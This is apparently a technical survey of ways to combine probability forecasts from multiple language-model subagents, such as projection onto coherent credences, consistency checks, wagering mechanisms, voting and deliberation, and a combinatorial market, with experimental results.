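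A short calculation gives the expected size of the clashes for negations and partitions, which the theorem does not. In a partition of m claims, each model's credences sum to 1, so the models' average credences do too. If a random draw picks the model for each claim independently, the variance of the mixed sum is the sum of the m claims' variances. Each claim's variance measures how much the models disagree about it. The mixed credences are usually |sum − 1|/√m from the nearest coherent point, so the expected squared distance is the average of the m variances.

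The observed figures were within 7% of this prediction, so the contradictions are about as large as the disagreements between the models. Taking more samples from each model didn't help. For three of the models, the average distance hardly changed when Kotawala raised the number of samples per question from 8 to 32.

### Four specialists and a total of 2.50

In the earlier example, four specialists each considered one sector that might produce the largest US stock market launch by an AI startup in 2026, and their credences summed to 2.50.

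Projection can repair these credences, but the result depends on how we measure distance. Under the squared distance that Kotawala uses, projection subtracts 0.375 from each credence. Hess and Levine show that under the distance that matches the logarithmic scoring rule, projection instead subtracts a constant from each credence's log-odds. The table also shows the result of dividing each credence by 2.5.

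| Specialist | Original credence | Squared distance | Logarithmic distance | Divided by 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.015 | 0.103 | 0.156 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.73 | 0.355 | 0.326 | 0.292 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.67 | 0.295 | 0.267 | 0.268 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.71 | 0.335 | 0.305 | 0.284 |

The squared-distance repair lowers the total quadratic penalty by 0.56 whichever sector wins. It also cuts the probability of Claude's sector to almost zero, though Claude's credence of 0.39 was the least inflated of the four. Dividing the four credences by 2.5 instead gives that sector about ten times the probability that the repair does.

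### How much repair improves forecasts

Kotawala compared the mixed credences with the outcomes. The table gives their Brier score before and after projection. This is the average squared error of the forecasts, so lower is better.

| Kind of group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.230 | 0.217 |
| Conjunction | 0.219 | 0.211 |
| Partition | 0.186 | 0.182 |
| Disjunction | 0.256 | 0.258 |

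The small increase for disjunctions points to errors in the data. Projection lowers the total quadratic penalty in every outcome consistent with the links. The average could therefore rise only if some recorded answers contradicted the links, for example by marking A as true and "A or B" as false. An orchestrator that supplied a wrong link could make its forecasts worse in the same way.

The financial benefit of repair also depends on whether the user of the credences already corrects contradictions. Kotawala simulated a bettor who divides money among the claims in proportion to their credences. Over 1,770 bets, projection increased the logarithm of the bettor's wealth by an average of 0.115 nats per bet, equivalent to about 12% more wealth. On the 1,252 bets where exactly one claim was true, the average gain was 0.168 nats. When the bettor's own strategy corrected contradictory credences,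 the gain on those 1,252 bets was only 0.006 nats, which could be chance.

The distance from coherence may be more useful as a warning. Repair did not increase wealth on the half of the bets closest to coherence, while the quarter farthest from it accounted for almost two-thirds of the improvement. An orchestrator could use the distance to decide which questions need another look.

### Asking models to fix the problem

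Kotawala also compared projection with three repairs that rely on language models, using partitions where each specialist had seen only its own claim.

| Method | Average distance | More than 0.05 from coherence |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.214 | 86% |
| Give each specialist web search results | 0.283 | 87% |
| Mention the partition in the prompt | 0.066 | 53% |
| Have another model combine the credences | 0.028 | 15% |
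| Projection | 0 | 0% |

The search and prompting tests used 30 partitions, and the others used 100. The average distance for the 30 partitions was 0.260 without repair. More evidence didn't remove the contradictions, because each specialist still answered without seeing the other claims.

The comparison favours projection, as Kotawala acknowledges, because the program received a precise list of the logical links, whereas the models had to work them out from the text. Models can also do better with more computation. In a separate test, a reasoning model that could question the specialists repeatedly before submitting its own list was coherent in all 200 trials. It used about 6.7 calls per claim, while projection needed one call per claim and about a millisecond of calculation.

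Asking one model about a whole group of linked questions at once improved accuracy much more than projection did. On groups of two or three questions, separate answers had an average Brier score of 0.220. Projecting them lowered the score to 0.208, while asking for all the answers together lowered it to 0.153. Correcting the models' typical overconfidence, using questions with known answers, gave 0.185. In these tests, contradictions between the answers therefore accounted for a fairly small part of their error.

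But a single model can answer all the questions together only if the relevant evidence fits in its context window. The specialists in Kotawala's main experiment had no separate files to read and answered from their training, so the experiment tests how well projection removes disagreement between models, not how well it combines what different subagents have found.

Averaging complete, coherent forecasts avoids the contradictions without any repair, but every model has to forecast every claim. With four models and 50 claims, that takes 200 answers instead of 50, and each model needs enough evidence to give a useful probability for every claim.

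All these results come from fairly small groups of claims whose links Kotawala knew in advance. For a large set of claims with many links, finding the nearest coherent credences can be as hard as it is for a market maker that removes arbitrage by projection.

### Consistency checks and an arbitraged forecaster

Kotawala took the negations, conjunctions and disjunctions from a dataset in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues had built the dataset to test whether contradictions can reveal a bad forecaster before anyone knows the outcomes. They defined ten checks, including one that compares the probabilities of a claim and its negation, and another that compares P(A) × P(B given A) with P(A and B).

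Paleka and colleagues treat a model's credences as prices in an LMSR with b = 1 and measure the largest profit that a trader could guarantee. If the model gives a claim a credence of p and its negation a credence of q, this profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

Credences of 0.5 and 0.6 allow a guaranteed profit of about 0.01, while credences of 0.89 and 0.01, which are also 0.1 away from summing to 1, allow one of about 0.057. The logarithmic measure is stricter near 0 and 1, where the difference between a 1% and an 11% chance can matter a lot.

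They tested eight language models from 2024, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, including the one on conditional probabilities, but other checks were not very informative. These correlations are useful for choosing between models, but they don't show that making a given model more consistent will make it more accurate.

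Paleka and colleagues tested that too with ArbitrageForecaster, which asks a model a question along with several logically related ones, then replaces the answers with the prices that would remain after an arbitrageur traded on their inconsistencies. This improved results on the checks it was designed to pass, but not on the other checks, and it didn't make the forecasts more accurate.

That result is consistent with the theorem that a coherent alternative always scores better, because the theorem concerns the total score for all the questions. Suppose a claim and its negation each have a credence of 0.6, and a repair lowers both to 0.5. The total quadratic penalty falls, but if the claim is true, the penalty on that claim alone rises from 0.16 to 0.25. Adding related questions and repairing the whole set is therefore not guaranteed to improve the score on the one question an orchestrator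 cares about.

### Finding every contradiction in a set

A fixed list of checks can miss contradictions that involve many claims. In August 2026, the economist Isaiah Andrews proposed a broader test in *Revealed Rationality*. The test uses the largest possible guaranteed profit as a penalty for incoherence. Andrews and Suproteem Sarkar applied it to 15 models the following month in *Dutch Books for Language Models*.

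Their test looks for the set of bets with the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked. In one example, a model gave credences of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges for a stock's next return, and 0.8167 to the combined range. A trader can make a guaranteed profit of 0.0111 by buying a third of a share of each separate range and selling a third of a share of the combined one. That profit equals the smallest change that makes the credences coherent, which is to raise the first two by 0.0111 each and lower the third by 0.0111.

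They asked about stock returns on 100 occasions, with each question in its own session. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, about a hundredfold difference. The more coherent models again tended to be more accurate, but Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, so a model can be far more coherent than another and only slightly better at forecasting.

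The remaining experiments used GPT-OSS-120B. Contradictions grew when the questions linked two stocks or several days. Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because the model gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases. But listing all 14 questions about the next day's return in a single prompt almost eliminated the contradictions. This agrees with Kotawala's finding that it is best to ask questions together when one model can handle them all.

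The test would be hard to apply to a large internal market because its calculation includes a condition for every possible outcome. These experiments had at most 256 outcomes, but 50 yes-or-no claims could have 2^50.

### Wagers that reveal who knows more

Projection treats a guess and a well-researched answer alike. A wagering mechanism instead asks each agent for a forecast and a stake, and uses the stakes as weights in an average. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, designed one for language models. An agent that wagers w receives

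w(s − r − cw),

where s is the score of its forecast under a proper scoring rule, r is a score based on the other agents' forecasts, and c is a constant that penalises large wagers.

The agent's forecast affects only s, so it does best to report its true credence, however much it wagers and whatever the others do. To find the best wager, let A be the amount by which the agent expects to beat the others, which is the expected value of s − r. Its expected payout is then wA − cw². The slope of this expression, A − 2cw, is zero at

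w = A/(2c).

The expression curves downward, so this is the maximum. If A is negative, the best wager is zero. Without the penalty, an agent's best wager would be either nothing or as much as the rules allow, so it would reveal much less about what the agent knows.

In the experiments, c was 0.5, and a forecast of p on a yes-or-no question would score 1 − (1 − p)² if the event happened and 1 − p² if it didn't. Suppose the other agents all forecast 0.5, which scores 0.75 either way. An agent with a credence of 0.8 expects to score 0.84 and wagers 0.09. With a credence of 0.9, it expects 0.91 and wagers 0.16.

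The weights are useful only if uninformed agents recognise that others may know more. An agent that relies on its own credence always expects to outscore anyone who disagrees with it. For example, an agent at 0.5 that faces a forecast of 0.8 expects to score 0.75 against 0.66, so it wagers the difference, 0.09. If both agents trust only themselves, they make equal wagers and the result is an ordinary average of 0.65.

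Luo and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network for each model to choose its wagers. The network takes the model's internal activity as input and uses past payouts to learn when that model tends to beat the others. This requires many questions with known answers and access to the model's internals, which companies don't usually give to users of closed models.

The sponsor's loss has a fixed limit, as in the LMSR. With these settings, it is at most 0.5 per question, regardless of how many agents take part or how much they wager.

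Luo and colleagues propose two versions of r, each with a weakness. If r is the average of the other agents' scores, an agent can sometimes profit without knowing anything. Suppose two others forecast 0.2 and 0.8 with equal wagers. Their scores average 0.66 whatever the outcome, while a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.75. If r is instead the score of the others' average forecast, this profit disappears, but an agent may then gain because another agent's forecast gets worse or better for reasons unrelated to the first agent's work.

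### Results against central weighting

Luo and colleagues compared their mechanism with a simple average and with a central network that takes every model's internal activity as input and learns how much weight to give each model. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions when r is the average of the others' scores.

| Agents and questions | Simple average | Wagers | Central weighting |
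|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies of a medical model, one with the relevant abstract | 71.7% | 87.0% | 87.8% |
| Four different models, medical exam questions | 76.5% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| Four different models, general exam questions | 85.2% | 86.8% | 87.1% |
| Four different models, one with the relevant abstract | 76.5% | 82.1% | 84.8% |

The wagers did nearly as well as the central network without giving anyone access to all the models. The top row is closest to the situation of subagents, because copies of one model had different information. But only one copy had evidence, and it would have been right 87.6% of the time on its own. The mechanism identified the informed copy, but there were no separate findings to combine.

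Wagering did less well in larger groups on a test where new evidence often makes the right forecast less confident. With four copies, the gap between the combined forecast and the true probabilities was 2.2 for wagers and 1.3 for central weighting, on a scale where 0 is perfect. With 12 copies, the gaps were 12.6 and 1.8. The informed copy still made the largest wager every time, so wagering probably did worse because the small wagers by the 11 uninformed copies added up.

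The mechanism scores each question separately, and an agent's weight can differ between questions, so the combined credences can be incoherent even when every agent is coherent. Suppose one agent gives a claim 0.9 and its negation 0.1, while another gives both 0.5. If the first agent has all the weight on the claim and the second has all the weight on its negation, the combined credences sum to 1.4. The orchestrator could repair this afterwards by projection. It could also treat all the claims as one large question, but then every agent would have to forecast the whole outcome space.

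### Voting and deliberation

Models can exchange arguments instead of stakes. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) compared deliberation with voting on 1,189 questions from the exchange Kalshi. The events had already happened, so the models had to determine the outcomes from search results, not forecast them. Three models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta saw the same sources.

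| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.42% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by stated confidence | 83.43% |
| Deliberation, then a vote | 76.11% |

Weighted voting produced only about 12 more correct answers than the best single model. The models tended to make the same mistakes, with error correlations between 0.53 and 0.69. By the formula for the effective number of forecasters, three models with correlations like these are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

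For deliberation, each model read the others' answers and reasoning and could then change its own answer. Kota attributes the drop in accuracy to confident but mistaken models persuading the others. Simply following the majority can't explain the drop, because adopting the first-round majority answer would have kept accuracy near 83%. The second prompt might also have made the models less accurate, even without the others' arguments. The experiment didn't include a control in which the models reconsidered alone, which could have separated these effects.

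The result doesn't rule out debate in general. In the market experiment by Begin and colleagues, debate did better than the market when only one of ten agents was hostile. Those agents answered from memory, though, while Kota's models all had the same documents and so had less to learn from one another.

Deliberation was also less likely than voting to answer a whole set of related questions correctly. Among 486 markets that appeared as more than one question, voting answered every question correctly in 78.2% and deliberation in 69.5%. This doesn't measure coherence directly, because a mix of right and wrong answers can still be logically consistent.

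Kota designed these systems to settle prediction markets, and an internal market could use them for claims that no outside source will settle. But settlement errors would distort prices. If the system gets 17% of claims wrong at random, a trader with a credence of 0.95 expects the security to pay only 0.95 × 0.83 + 0.05 × 0.17, or 0.80, and will stop buying at that price. When all three models agreed with high confidence, which happened on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.87% of the time. At that error rate, the same trader would keep buying until the price reached 0.93.

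### What a market could add

Of these methods, only a combinatorial market would both reward subagents for honest forecasts and keep linked claims coherent while the subagents respond to each other. But if the orchestrator trusts its subagents to report honestly, the incentives matter less, and projection or a joint answer from one model is much simpler.

| Method | Coherence across linked claims | Accuracy in tests | Incentive to be honest | Main cost |
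|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of complete forecasts | Yes, if each forecast is coherent and the weights never change | Falls when most agents know nothing | None | Every agent answers every claim |
| Projection | Yes, for the links supplied | Small gains, none on disjunctions | None | One answer per claim, plus a search that can be hard for large sets |
| One model answers all claims together | Nearly complete in a small set | Much better than projection on small groups | Not needed for a single forecaster | One model must take in all the evidence |
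| Another model combines the credences | Usually close | Tested mainly for coherence | None | At least one extra call |
| Voting | Not enforced | About 1 point above the best single model | None | Several models answer each question |
| Deliberation | Not enforced | About 6 points below the best single model | None | At least two rounds of answers |
| Wagers | Not enforced between questions | Usually close to central weighting | Yes, if agents care only about the payout | Training on questions with known answers |
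| Combinatorial LMSR | Yes, for the links supplied | Untested with language models | Yes for a single trade, but waiting or bluffing can pay | Repeated trades and prices that can be #P-hard to compute |
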